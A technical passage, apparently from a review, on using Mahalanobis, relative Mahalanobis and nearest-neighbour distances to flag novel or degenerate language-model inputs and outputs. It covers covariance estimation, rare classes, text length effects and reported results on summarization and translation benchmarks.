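and average (2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)) over all classes, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the average squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, taken over random directions. If every class had either 51% more or 51% less variance than the shared matrix in all directions, the measure would be 0.26.

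Unit normalization lowered SwinV2's score from 0.26 to 0.12 and DeiT3's from 0.24 to 0.15, while the augreg model's stayed at 0.05. Sampling error is too small to explain these values. For Gaussian data with n examples per class, it adds only about 2/n, which is less than 0.002 here. It would add about 0.02 with the 100 requests per intent in CLINC150, so the test also works for classes too small to have an invertible covariance matrix of their own.

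Familiar images that MD wrongly flagged showed the same imbalance. They came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalization and 728 after. If every class were equally likely to produce a false alarm, they would have come from roughly 900.

Class-based RMD depends less on the classes having equal spreads, because only the directions that separate the classes can still favor one class over another. The other directions cancel out, however widely a text's own class is spread.

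Linderman and colleagues give each class its own covariance matrix but pull it toward the shared one. Their model estimates the strength of this pull from the familiar data. If the pull is very strong, all classes share one matrix, and if it is weak, each class's matrix depends mainly on that class's own data. In simulations with 10 classes of 20 points each in two dimensions, their method beat RMD when the classes had different shapes. Fitting each class separately worked well only with many more points per class.

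The pull wasn't enough to make full covariance matrices work on ImageNet. But a class that varied more than average in one dimension usually did so in nearly all of them, so a single scale factor per class can describe much of the difference in variance between classes. The version with this factor slightly beat RMD on near-OOD images, but its AUROC on far-OOD images fell from 0.926 to 0.907.

For text, a simple version would divide each class's MD by the average MD of that class's held-out members. This is enough if the reviewer only compares outputs from the same task. Comparing outputs across classes also requires the determinant term from the Gaussian density.

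### Several clusters under one Gaussian

Users without labels often fit a single Gaussian to all familiar texts, even though the texts may form several clusters. *Rainproof* shows such clusters in plots of a translation model's input vectors along their two main axes.

How much a single Gaussian hurts detection depends on how far apart the clusters are. Suppose two equally large clusters lie 40 within-cluster standard deviations apart along one axis, and a novel text lies midway between them. With one mean per cluster, this position adds 400 to the text's MD, almost nine times the standard deviation of familiar scores in 1,024 dimensions. With a single Gaussian, the variance along that axis is 401 and the text lies at the mean, so it scores about 1 lower than an average familiar text. The other 1,023 directions are unaffected, so a single Gaussian can still detect text that differs from the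 reference set in many small ways.

This may be why MD held up fairly well in *Rainproof* despite the clusters. Its AUROC was 0.92 when the input was in the wrong language, 0.84 for unfamiliar kinds of dialogue and 0.78 for text from another domain, such as medical documents. Scores based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86 on the same tests. They differ from MD in much more than the number of clusters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the single Gaussian.

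A user can test the single-Gaussian assumption directly by fitting both a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians to the reference set, then comparing the probability each assigns to held-out texts. If the mixture is clearly better, the user can switch to a separate mean for each cluster or to nearest-neighbor distance.

Data depth, a family of scores from statistics, doesn't need a Gaussian, but most forms still assume one center. In one dimension, a text's depth is the share of familiar texts on its left or on its right, whichever is smaller. Versions for many dimensions combine the depths along many directions. Depth depends only on the order of the texts, so extreme values can't distort it much. But the point midway between two equal clusters has half the familiar texts on each side, which gives it the highest possible depth. Most forms of depth would therefore need separate groups,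 just as MD does.

For corpus-based RMD, the background Gaussian is probably the worse fit of the two because web pages are so diverse. It assigns high density to the gaps between kinds of web page, so a text in such a gap has a small background distance and a relatively high RMD.

### A few dimensions with very large values

Transformer language models often have a few feature dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity then depend mostly on those dimensions. In principle, MD and RMD don't have this problem. Multiplying a dimension by 1,000 multiplies its variance by a million, and the inverse covariance exactly cancels the change.

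Large dimensions cause trouble for MD mainly by disrupting the repairs for other failures. Unit normalization, for example, can create the kind of variation it is supposed to remove. If one dimension has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while the other 1,023 have values of about 1, a text with 90 in the large dimension has a vector length of 95.5, and a text with 110 has a length of 114.6. Normalization divides each text's values by its length, so in the other dimensions the first text's values become 20% larger than the second's, and their squares 44% larger.

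Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, recommends unit normalization partly for cases where one component dominates the variance. But dividing a vector by its length doesn't change the proportions between its dimensions. It works better to divide each dimension by its standard deviation first. In the example, the large dimension then has values of 9 and 11, and the two lengths differ by less than 2%. Subtracting the mean before normalizing would be a mistake with a single Gaussian, because every text would then be equally far from the mean.

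Limited numerical precision can also cause errors in MD. If the largest variance is 100 million times the smallest, 32-bit arithmetic can lose the smallest variances entirely, and the directions with those variances have the most weight in MD. The ratio of the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest shows whether this is a risk. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, then computing the covariance matrix and its inverse with 64-bit numbers, usually avoids the problem.

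### Too few texts to estimate the covariance

MD fits its own reference set better than it fits new texts. With n reference texts from a single Gaussian, those texts have an average MD of d, but new texts from the same source average about

d / (1 − d/n).

With 10,000 texts and 1,024 dimensions, the averages are 1,024 for the reference texts and 1,141 for new familiar texts. With 4,096 dimensions, they are 4,096 and 6,940. The new texts score higher because the estimated matrix gets some variances too low by chance, and MD divides by them. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates with 4,096 dimensions would range from about 0.13 to 2.7, so MD would give some deviations almost eight times too much weight.

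The table shows this effect for exactly Gaussian texts. The fourth column assumes that the user sets the threshold to accept 95% of the reference texts themselves, and so expects to flag 5% of new familiar texts. The last column assumes a shift that would give an AUROC of 0.92 if the covariance matrix were known exactly.

| Reference texts | Dimensions | Average MD of new familiar texts | New familiar texts flagged | AUROC |
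|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 540 | 24% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 1,141 | 80% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 | 100% | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 | 61% | 0.92 |

The threshold becomes unreliable well before the ranking does. Even with 100,000 reference texts, a threshold set on those texts would flag most new familiar texts, while the AUROC would barely change. Strong correlations between dimensions don't reduce this problem, because MD rescales every direction to the same variance.

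The remedy is to set the threshold on familiar texts that were not used to fit the means or the covariance matrix. With 1,000 such texts, the threshold is the score that 950 of them fall below, and it will usually accept between about 93.5% and 96.5% of familiar texts. This also corrects the threshold for heavy tails, but it does not reduce the overlap they cause.

*Rainproof* sets its threshold so that at least 80% of the training texts pass, on the grounds that even carefully assembled datasets can contain many outliers. If the same texts were also used to estimate the covariance matrix for MD, this threshold would flag more than 20% of new texts of the familiar kind.

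A similar mistake is to rank new outputs together with texts from the reference set. The new outputs will look more novel merely because they were not in that set. For corpus-based RMD, a reference set much smaller than the background inflates the distance to the reference set more than the distance to the background. With 10,000 reference texts and a very large background, this alone would add about 117 to the RMD of every new familiar text in 1,024 dimensions.

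### Shrinkage, PCA and robust estimates

Shrinkage reduces the estimation error by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + ατI.

Here τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and τ = 1, an estimated variance of 0.13 becomes 0.39, and a variance of 2.7 becomes 2.2. Standard formulas compute α from the reference set alone.

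Shrinkage also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer texts than dimensions, as with the 200 correct responses per template that Mondorf and colleagues used. In directions where the reference texts don't vary, shrinkage sets the variance to ατ, so the choice of α determines how much a deviation in those directions raises the score.

A dimension with very large variance can make this repair fail too. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 100,000 and the other 1,023 have variances between 0.1 and 10, with an average of 1. Then τ is about 99. Even with α at 0.1, a variance of 0.1 becomes about 10 and a variance of 10 becomes about 19. The hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold, so MD behaves almost like straight-line distance among the ordinary dimensions. Again, the user should first divide each dimension by its standard deviation.

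Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the most variance. With 10,000 texts, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 256 lowers the inflation of new texts' scores from 69% to under 3%. But the discarded directions may contain the signal, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers. Janiak and colleagues found the same with one vision transformer, where the best detection came mostly from the directions with the least variance. If one dimension has a variance of 100,000, as above, it accounts for almost 99% of the total, so a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would keep only that dimension.

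The best form of PCA seems to depend on the model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested PCA with many novelty scores for images. Fitting PCA to all familiar images together improved most scores for convolutional networks, but using a separate PCA for the predicted class worked better for fine-tuned vision transformers.

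Errors in the reference set need a different kind of repair, because they make similar errors harder to detect. Suppose 95% of the reference values in one dimension have mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% are bad outputs with a value of 10. The bad outputs move the mean to 0.5 and raise the variance to 5.7. Another bad output at 10 then has an MD of about 16, instead of the 100 it would have with a clean reference set.

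A robust covariance estimate is meant to exclude outliers. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of texts, often between half and three quarters of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, so that the subset fills the smallest volume. It starts with a random subset, computes every text's MD, keeps the texts with the lowest distances and repeats until the subset stops changing. Several random starts make a poor result less likely.

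Robust density estimation first reduces the dimension of the vectors with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns. It then fits a Gaussian to the reduced vectors with the minimum covariance determinant, which needs many more texts than dimensions. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty scores for text generation, includes this method alongside MD and RMD.

Robust estimates can't distinguish errors from legitimate texts of a rare kind. Both lie far from most of the data, so the estimate can exclude both, which raises their scores. If an expert has already checked the reference set, an ordinary estimate with some shrinkage is probably better.

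### Which feature spaces favor MD or RMD

RMD suits well-separated classes of similar shape, as its link to a Dirichlet process mixture implies. The proof by Linderman and colleagues also requires that, in every direction, the whole reference set varies much more than any single class. CLINC150 can't meet this condition, because the means of its 150 intents can't differ in all 768 directions.

The two scores can still match when this condition is not met. The two CIFAR collections also have fewer classes than dimensions, but the scores agreed almost exactly on them because the mixture's Gaussian for a new class has the same covariance as RMD's background Gaussian.

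Janiak and colleagues measured the shape of many image models' feature spaces and compared it with the models' detection results. RMD's performance was related mostly to the shape of the individual classes, while the performance of a single marginal Gaussian was related to the overall shape of the data. Class-conditional MD fell in between.

One measure predicted the results of all three. It is the product of the local intrinsic dimension and the rate at which the variances within classes fall from largest to smallest. The local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a point's 50 nearest neighbors spread out. Detection was better when this product was lower. When the variances fall steeply, many directions have very little variance, and MD depends heavily on those directions.

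They also split MD exactly into two factors, the squared Euclidean length of the deviation and a weight that depends on its direction. Both factors varied a lot among familiar images, but longer deviations tended to have lower weights, so the variation partly canceled out. A user whose MD scores have heavy tails can compute the two factors separately to see which varies more. Normalization is natural to try if it is the length, and shrinkage if it is the weight.

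Making classes tighter can worsen novelty detection. Ray trained a small network on ten classes of images, adding a training term that pulls each class toward its mean. Classification accuracy rose, but the average AUROC of a detector built on MD fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one small study, and the detector also included a component trained on some of the novel images.

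Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the geometry of a trained classifier to predict which novelty scores would suit it. They took eight measurements, such as how tightly the classes cluster and how evenly their means are spaced. They fitted a predictor to one type of convolutional network and used it to select scores for another type, without using any novel images for the second type. This closed 55% to 80% of the gap between always using the best single score and making the best possible choice. Several of the eight measurements use the weights of the classifier's final layer, so they would need replacing for a text generator, whose final layer predicts tokens instead of classes. The measure from Janiak and colleagues needs only feature vectors and a division into groups, so it is easier to try on text.

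## Rare, short and degenerate text

A threshold set on held-out familiar texts controls the overall rate of false alarms, but not which texts trigger them. Many legitimate topics, formats and languages each occur rarely in generated text, and these can account for most of the false alarms. Short outputs also tend to score high. Repetitive or formulaic failures can score very high or very low, depending on whether the reference set contains them.

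### Rare classes under Mahalanobis distance

Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance (MD) needs a mean for every class, and a rare class has few texts to average. If the average uses N texts, its error has a covariance of Σ/N. A new member of the class then deviates from the estimated mean with a covariance of Σ(1 + 1/N), so its expected MD rises from d to

d(1 + 1/N).

The table applies this to Gaussian classes with 1,024 dimensions. The threshold flags 5% of new texts from classes whose means are known exactly.

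| Texts behind the class mean | Average MD of new members | New members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,229 | 99% |
| 10 | 1,126 | 70% |
| 30 | 1,058 | 19% |
| 100 | 1,034 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 5% |

With ten texts, the average score is more than two standard deviations too high. The ten texts themselves score too low, averaging d(1 − 1/N), or 922, because each helped to set the mean. Scoring the reference set therefore won't reveal the problem.

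Multiplying each class's MD by N/(N + 1) removes the excess on average. The correction matters less if all classes are equally small, because the scores of all familiar texts then rise together, and so does a threshold set on held-out texts.

A rare class also has little influence on the shared covariance matrix, so if its texts vary 20% more than average in every direction, their MD is 20% higher. Having only five texts in the class raises MD by the same amount.

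Without labels, a single Gaussian covers everything. Suppose a kind of text makes up a share ε of the reference set and lies far from the rest in one direction. These texts increase the variance in that direction themselves, so their position there can add at most about

(1 − ε)/ε

to their MD, however far out they are. The limit is 99 for a kind that makes up 1% of the reference set and 999 for one that makes up 0.1%. There is no limit for a kind that is absent, so adding even a few examples can lower its scores a lot.

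### Rare kinds with fewer than k examples

The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance does not require estimating a class mean. But if the reference set has fewer than k texts of some kind, the k-th neighbor of a new text of that kind must be of a different kind.

Suppose 10,000 reference texts form two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, 40 standard deviations apart, and a text's score is the distance to its 1,000th nearest neighbor. New members of the larger cluster score about 44, with a spread of only about 0.5. New members of the smaller cluster score about 48 if it has 1,001 reference texts, but about 57 if it has 999. Removing two reference texts therefore changes a new member's score from mildly unusual to extreme.

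For summarization, Ren and colleagues used k = 1,000, the value Sun and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests. They acknowledge that another value might suit text better, but finding it would take a separate validation set. In the image tests, k was never much larger than the number of images in a class. For CIFAR-100, k was 200 and each class had 500 images. A varied collection of text, however, may contain hundreds of kinds of text with fewer than 1,000 examples each.

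Random subsampling affects rare kinds of text most. If a user keeps a random 1% of the texts, a kind with 100 examples has a 37% chance of disappearing.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance compares two kinds of rarity

Class-based relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) doesn't cancel the error in a rare class's mean. If the class has N texts in d dimensions, that error raises a new member's distance to the class by d/N but doesn't change its distance to the background Gaussian. With ten texts and 1,024 dimensions, the new member's RMD rises by 102.

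The effect is larger under RMD than under MD because RMD varies less. With 150 well-separated classes, only 149 directions remain after the subtraction, and the scores of ordinary texts have a standard deviation of about 17. The rare class's scores are therefore about six standard deviations too high, compared with about two under MD. Subtracting d/N from the rare class's RMD scores corrects their average.

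The result of corpus-based RMD depends on how common a kind of text is in the reference set and in the broad corpus. In the table, this kind of text lies 40 standard deviations from all other text in one direction. The last three columns show how much that direction contributes to each distance.

| Share of reference set | Share of corpus | MD | Background distance | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 93 | 19 | 74 |
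| 1% | 0.2% | 93 | 380 | −287 |
| 0 | 5% | 1,601 | 19 | 1,582 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,601 | 1,601 | 0 |

RMD gives a high score to a kind of text that is rarer in the reference set than in the corpus, and a low score to one that is more common in the reference set. A kind that is absent from both, as some garbled outputs may be, can get an ordinary RMD score even though MD would rank it at the top.

### Experiments with rare classes

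The evidence on long-tailed reference data comes almost entirely from image classifiers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* that common detection methods get much worse when some training classes are rare. They attribute this to the models confusing rare familiar classes with novel images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) adds that common classes also cause errors, because a classifier assigns them such large regions that novel images often fall inside. *MARVEL* (2026) attributes unstable distance scores to the features of rare classes, which it describes as sparse, uneven across directions and biased toward the directions of common classes.

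In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) tested repairs on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The table shows the AUROC of four forms of MD for their simplest classifier, averaged over several sets of novel images.

| Feature vectors | Covariance matrix | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
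| Raw | One per class | 0.465 | 0.504 |
| Raw | Shared | 0.454 | 0.548 |
| Unit length | One per class | 0.777 | 0.720 |
| Unit length | Shared | 0.857 | 0.784 |

The standard method, with raw vectors and a shared covariance matrix, performed close to chance. Scaling vectors to unit length accounted for most of the improvement. In these classifiers, the vectors of rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes, so raw Mahalanobis distance partly measured how often a class had appeared in training.

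Unit normalization with a shared matrix beat raw MD with separate matrices for nine of the 11 models trained on the CIFAR-10 data and was slightly worse for the other two. On a harder near-OOD test with ImageNet classes, it raised the simplest classifier's AUROC only from 0.529 to 0.635. All these figures combine rare and common familiar images, so they don't show how many false alarms still came from the rare classes.

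It is unknown whether a text generator also produces longer vectors for rare kinds of text. A user can check by comparing average vector lengths across topics or languages.

The closest experiment on text uses few examples of every class instead of a long tail. Talur and colleagues found that MD detected novel intents poorly with five examples per intent, and proposed a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix. Some correction is necessary because five requests for each of CLINC150's 150 intents give only 750 requests. Subtracting the 150 class means leaves at most 600 independent directions, too few to invert a covariance matrix with 768 dimensions.

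In their translation tests, Ren and colleagues treated legal texts as novel, and RMD may have made this specialized kind of text look too familiar. When computed on the inputs, plain MD had an AUROC of 0.511. RMD had 0.389 with a background of sentence pairs from the web, and 0.269 with a background of sentences from general web pages. RMD therefore usually rated the legal texts as more familiar than held-out texts from the reference source.

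The legal texts may not have been very novel. The training data contained 48.8% of their distinct words and 45.4% of those in the held-out familiar texts. If legal wording is also more common in the training data than on the web, subtracting the background distance would lower their scores further, as in the second row of the table on RMD. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why short outputs score high

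A text's feature vector is the average of its token vectors, and this average varies more when the text is short. If the token vectors were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the average would be proportional to 1/T for a text of T tokens. Real texts also differ in subject and style, which adds variance that doesn't shrink with length.

The table shows the expected MD with 1,024 dimensions if all reference texts have 23 tokens. The columns differ in how much of the variance among those texts comes from chance variation in their tokens.

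| Tokens in the output | All of the variance | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,888 | 3,456 | 1,510 |
| 23 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 236 | 630 | 945 |

Even in the last column, a four-token output lies almost 11 standard deviations above the average for familiar texts. Long outputs can score too low, even when they are novel. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction would normally be easy to detect, but it adds only 92 to the MD, so a novel 100-token output in the middle column would score just 722, well below an ordinary reference text.

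In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured how much text length affects cosine similarity. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each one to lengths between 10 and 150 words so that only length varied, and computed the average cosine similarity between comments.

With averaged vectors from DeBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, so the average squared distance between them fell by two thirds, from 0.192 to 0.064. With independent tokens it would have fallen by 93%. If one part of the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/T and the rest stays constant, the two distances imply that the shrinking part is about half of the variance at 23 words. The middle column may therefore be the most realistic, though MD weights directions differently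 from straight-line distance.

The size of the effect depends on the encoder. Similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet, although both encoders were trained to compare sentences. On answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, similarity was nearly constant with BGE, but with mpnet it fell as answers got longer, up to about 40 words.

Short comments also had a different average position. When Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean from DeBERTa's vectors and normalized them again, similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments therefore lie in their own regions, away from the mean. This offset would also add to MD, so a very long output can score high too.

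Local errors can be hard to detect in long outputs. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether embeddings reflect a change to a single sentence. Performance was on average 9.4% lower on texts of several sentences than on single sentences, and 15.4% lower on paragraphs. Averaging should cause such a drop, because if a text becomes twice as long, one odd sentence moves the average half as far and contributes a quarter as much to squared distance.

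*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes that length itself is the cause. It compares texts lengthened by repeating sentences with texts lengthened by adding new ones, and attributes the effects to averaging and to changes in meaning within a text. This fits the variance argument, because repeating a sentence adds tokens but little new variation to average out.

### Correcting for length

RMD cancels the extra variation of short outputs only in directions where the background Gaussian has the same variance as the reference Gaussian. If the background has twice the variance in every direction, a four-token output in the middle column of the length table has an MD of 3,456 and a background distance of 1,728. Its RMD is therefore 1,728, compared with 512 for a typical familiar text. The output is about 54 standard deviations above typical familiar text with either RMD or MD.

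Class-based RMD helps more, because most directions cancel. With ten well-separated classes, nine directions remain and the excess falls to about five standard deviations.

If the corpus texts are much longer than the reference texts, their averages vary less, and corpus-based RMD may even decrease for short outputs. A user should therefore fit both Gaussians to texts of similar length.

A more direct remedy is to compare each output only with reference texts of similar length. Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each range of lengths needs a lot of data. Using one fitted score for all lengths and converting it to a percentile among held-out reference texts in the same range needs less data, perhaps a few hundred texts per range.

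An earlier study by Liu found that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, relative to comments by liberal users. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and this reproduced 81% of the difference. When they compared comments only within each of five length ranges, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

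The same replacement test works for novelty scores. For each of the fifty highest-scoring outputs, a user can draw a held-out reference text of the same length and score it. If these texts score nearly as high, the ranking mostly reflects length.

If an answer is bad partly because it is short, matching by length can hide the problem. An empty answer, or one that stops after three words, can look normal when compared with other very short texts. Flagging extreme lengths separately avoids missing these cases.

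### Boilerplate, repetition and refusals

The sentence "All images are copyrighted", found by Ren and colleagues, is the best-documented degenerate output in this literature. They print two examples from the CNN and Daily Mail articles. One article was about a man who fled from police into a creek in his underwear, and the other was about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Both summaries consisted of this sentence alone and received the lowest possible human rating. They also had the two highest combined scores for perplexity and output RMD among the summaries from that source.

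The distance may reflect the sentence's content, its length or both. The copyright sentence has four words, while the human-written summaries average about 23, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019), which describes the BBC collection. The example shows that a distance can help find a degenerate output unlike the reference set, but not that it would find one of normal length.

A different reference set could have hidden the same failure. In *Automatically Discarding Straplines to Improve Data Quality for Abstractive News Summarization*, Keleg, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) studied news summaries collected automatically from web pages. Many were teasers rather than summaries, such as "Don't expect to be riding one by 2020", and some newspapers reused the same text for many articles. When they trained a model on the New York Times part of the data, one sentence made up 10% of its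 outputs. After they removed the suspected teasers and other noise, about a fifth of the training examples, every output was unique.

Anyone who used the original training summaries as the reference set would have included the text that taught the model to repeat itself. Using the model's unreviewed outputs could be worse. If a reference set of n texts contains N copies of the same vector, the MD of that vector to a single Gaussian is at most

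n/N − 1.

A text that appears 1,000 times among 10,000 texts has an MD of at most 9, while an ordinary text averages 1,024 in 1,024 dimensions. Even if the text appears only ten times, its MD is below that average. In practice the copies' vectors differ slightly because the hidden states also depend on the input, but a stock sentence can still look like the most familiar text in the collection.

Removing duplicates before fitting helps here, as it does for kNN. Reading a few of the lowest-scoring outputs can also reveal a stock sentence.

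If the reference set doesn't contain the stock sentence, all its copies may receive almost the same high score. If 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs are copies, they could fill a reviewer's entire list of the fifty highest-scoring outputs. Grouping near-duplicates and showing one from each group, with a count, leaves room on the list for other failures.

Refusals by a chat model probably behave like boilerplate, because they tend to use a few standard phrasings. They will score high against a reference set of helpful answers and low against one with many refusals. Neither score shows whether the model was right to refuse.

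A looping output is long but contains little distinct text. If a four-token phrase repeats 25 times, the output's average vector may stay close to that of a single copy. The output would then have an MD of about 3,456 in the middle column of the length table, compared with 630 for a normal 100-token text. Comparing outputs with others of the same length should therefore make loops easier to find. This calculation ignores how a token's hidden state changes with position and context, and none of these studies measured how the three distances rank loops.

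### Human-written and model-written references

A human-written reference set, like the one Ren and colleagues used for outputs, contains few of the model's stock sentences, so these sentences score as novel. However, ordinary model text may also differ from human text.

Suppose every output of a model differs from human writing by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 1,024 directions. A threshold that flags 5% of human texts would then flag about 60% of the model's outputs, including good ones. The offset hardly changes how the outputs rank against each other, because they all share it. It also has little effect on the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues report, since the model wrote both the familiar and the novel outputs in their tests. Users can account for the offset by setting the threshold from the scores of held-out outputs that the model wrote for familiar inputs.

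*Rainproof* builds its reference from outputs the model generates for familiar inputs. For each output, it stores the average of the model's next-token probability distributions. A new output's score is the smallest divergence between its average distribution and any stored one, much like kNN with k = 1. The difference between human and model writing no longer affects the score, but any failure that is common on familiar inputs becomes part of the reference.

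A reviewer who has reference sets of both the model's usual text and human writing can use them to look for different problems. Outputs far from the model's usual text are probably one-off failures or responses to unusual requests. Outputs that are typical of the model but far from human writing are more likely to be recurring patterns, and the reviewer may need to read only a few examples of each.

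## Measured comparisons on summarization and translation

In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance (MD), relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance on summarization, but only MD and RMD on translation. In February 2026, Hofmann and colleagues used all three as baselines for a new method on both tasks. RMD beat MD on most datasets in both studies, but their results differ on whether kNN beats MD.

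### BBC summaries against other sources

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a transformer built for summarization, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The reference set and the C4 background set each had 10,000 texts. The kNN distance used unit-length vectors with k = 1,000.

The novel texts came from five collections. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom (articles from 38 publications) contain news and count as near OOD. Reddit TIFU (informal stories), ForumSum (forum threads) and SAMSum (chat dialogues) count as far OOD. To check this division, Ren and colleagues measured how many word sequences each collection shares with the training data. On their overlap index, held-out BBC articles scored 7.3, the two news collections scored 6.2 and 5.3, and the other three scored between 1.2 and 2.8.

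The table shows AUROCs for the article (input) and for the model's summary (output). The classifier is a logistic regression trained to separate reference vectors from background vectors.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, kNN | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Input, RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
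| Input, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output, MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, kNN | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Output, RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance beat Mahalanobis distance in all ten comparisons. The gain was large only for news-article inputs, because Mahalanobis distance already detected the far out-of-distribution collections almost perfectly. Nearest-neighbor distance beat relative Mahalanobis distance once, on CNN/Daily Mail inputs.

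MD detected CNN and Daily Mail material much better from the model's summaries (0.944) than from the articles (0.651). Ren and colleagues suggest that when the model fails, for example by repeating itself or writing irrelevant text, its summary looks very different from a human-written one, even though the article is ordinary news.

Perplexity did worse than all three distances on every collection. Averaging it over ten summaries, each generated with random parts of the network switched off, improved its performance but took ten times as much computation. The averaged score still did worse than MD on every collection.

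None of these scores shows which part of a text is unusual. To find out, Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In a Newsroom article with tweets mixed into the text, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it. A reviewer could do the same with a long output, which would take one extra pass through the model per sentence.

### English-French translation

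For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on English-French sentence pairs from WMT15, a dataset from a 2015 translation workshop. The reference set and the ParaCrawl background set each had 100,000 pairs. They didn't report kNN results for this task. The table shows AUROCs for seven of the nine novel sets.

| Score | News 2014 | Law | Medical | Koran | IT | Subtitles | Reddit |
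|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, MD | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
| Input, RMD | 0.798 | 0.389 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Input, classifier | 0.864 | 0.485 | 0.813 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Output, perplexity | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.633 |
| Output, MD | 0.609 | 0.482 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.794 |
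| Output, RMD | 0.786 | 0.355 | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Output, classifier | 0.822 | 0.507 | 0.783 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.931 |

RMD beat MD on every set except the legal texts. The input AUROC averaged 0.843 for RMD and 0.691 for MD across all nine sets. Detection was harder than in summarization, perhaps because single sentences differ less between sources than whole documents do.

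The News 2014 column shows that text can count as novel even when the model should handle it. Ren and colleagues used this set to report the quality of their translation model, but RMD still separated it from held-out training text with an AUROC of 0.798.

### Why RMD makes legal texts look familiar

RMD did worse than chance only on the legal texts. These texts were about as far from the reference mean as the held-out texts were, but farther from the background, so subtracting the background distance made them look more familiar.

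They share word sequences with the training data, as well as single words. On an overlap index that counts both, with sequences of up to four words, they scored 7.7, compared with 8.3 for held-out texts. No other novel set scored above 5.1. The model also translated them better than any other set.

Hofmann and colleagues found the same reversal with an English-French model they trained themselves. On legal inputs, the AUROC was 0.605 for MD, 0.548 for kNN and 0.301 for RMD. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, and the subtraction in RMD causes most of it.

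In their tests, RMD also did worse than MD on medical inputs (0.672 against 0.786) and IT inputs (0.882 against 0.933), though it had been clearly better on both in the 2022 tests. Corpus-based RMD may be weak on specialized writing more generally, but how weak seems to depend on the model.

Giving the legal texts a low score is a miss only if the reviewer wants to find them. If the task is to find text unlike anything in the training data, the low score may be right.

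### Changing the background corpus

Ren and colleagues also replaced ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4. For the eight novel sets other than law, RMD's input AUROC changed by at most 0.05, and the average rose from 0.899 to 0.911. They conclude that the method isn't particularly sensitive to the choice of background.

That conclusion covers only the choice between two broad web collections, both of which include the kinds of text in the test sets. Even so, switching the background from ParaCrawl to C4 made RMD score the legal texts as even more familiar, and the logistic classifier's AUROC on them fell from 0.485 to 0.285. Legal wording may be rarer on general web pages than on the bilingual websites behind ParaCrawl, which would make legal texts even less similar to the background.

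### The logistic classifier detects the shift but not its size

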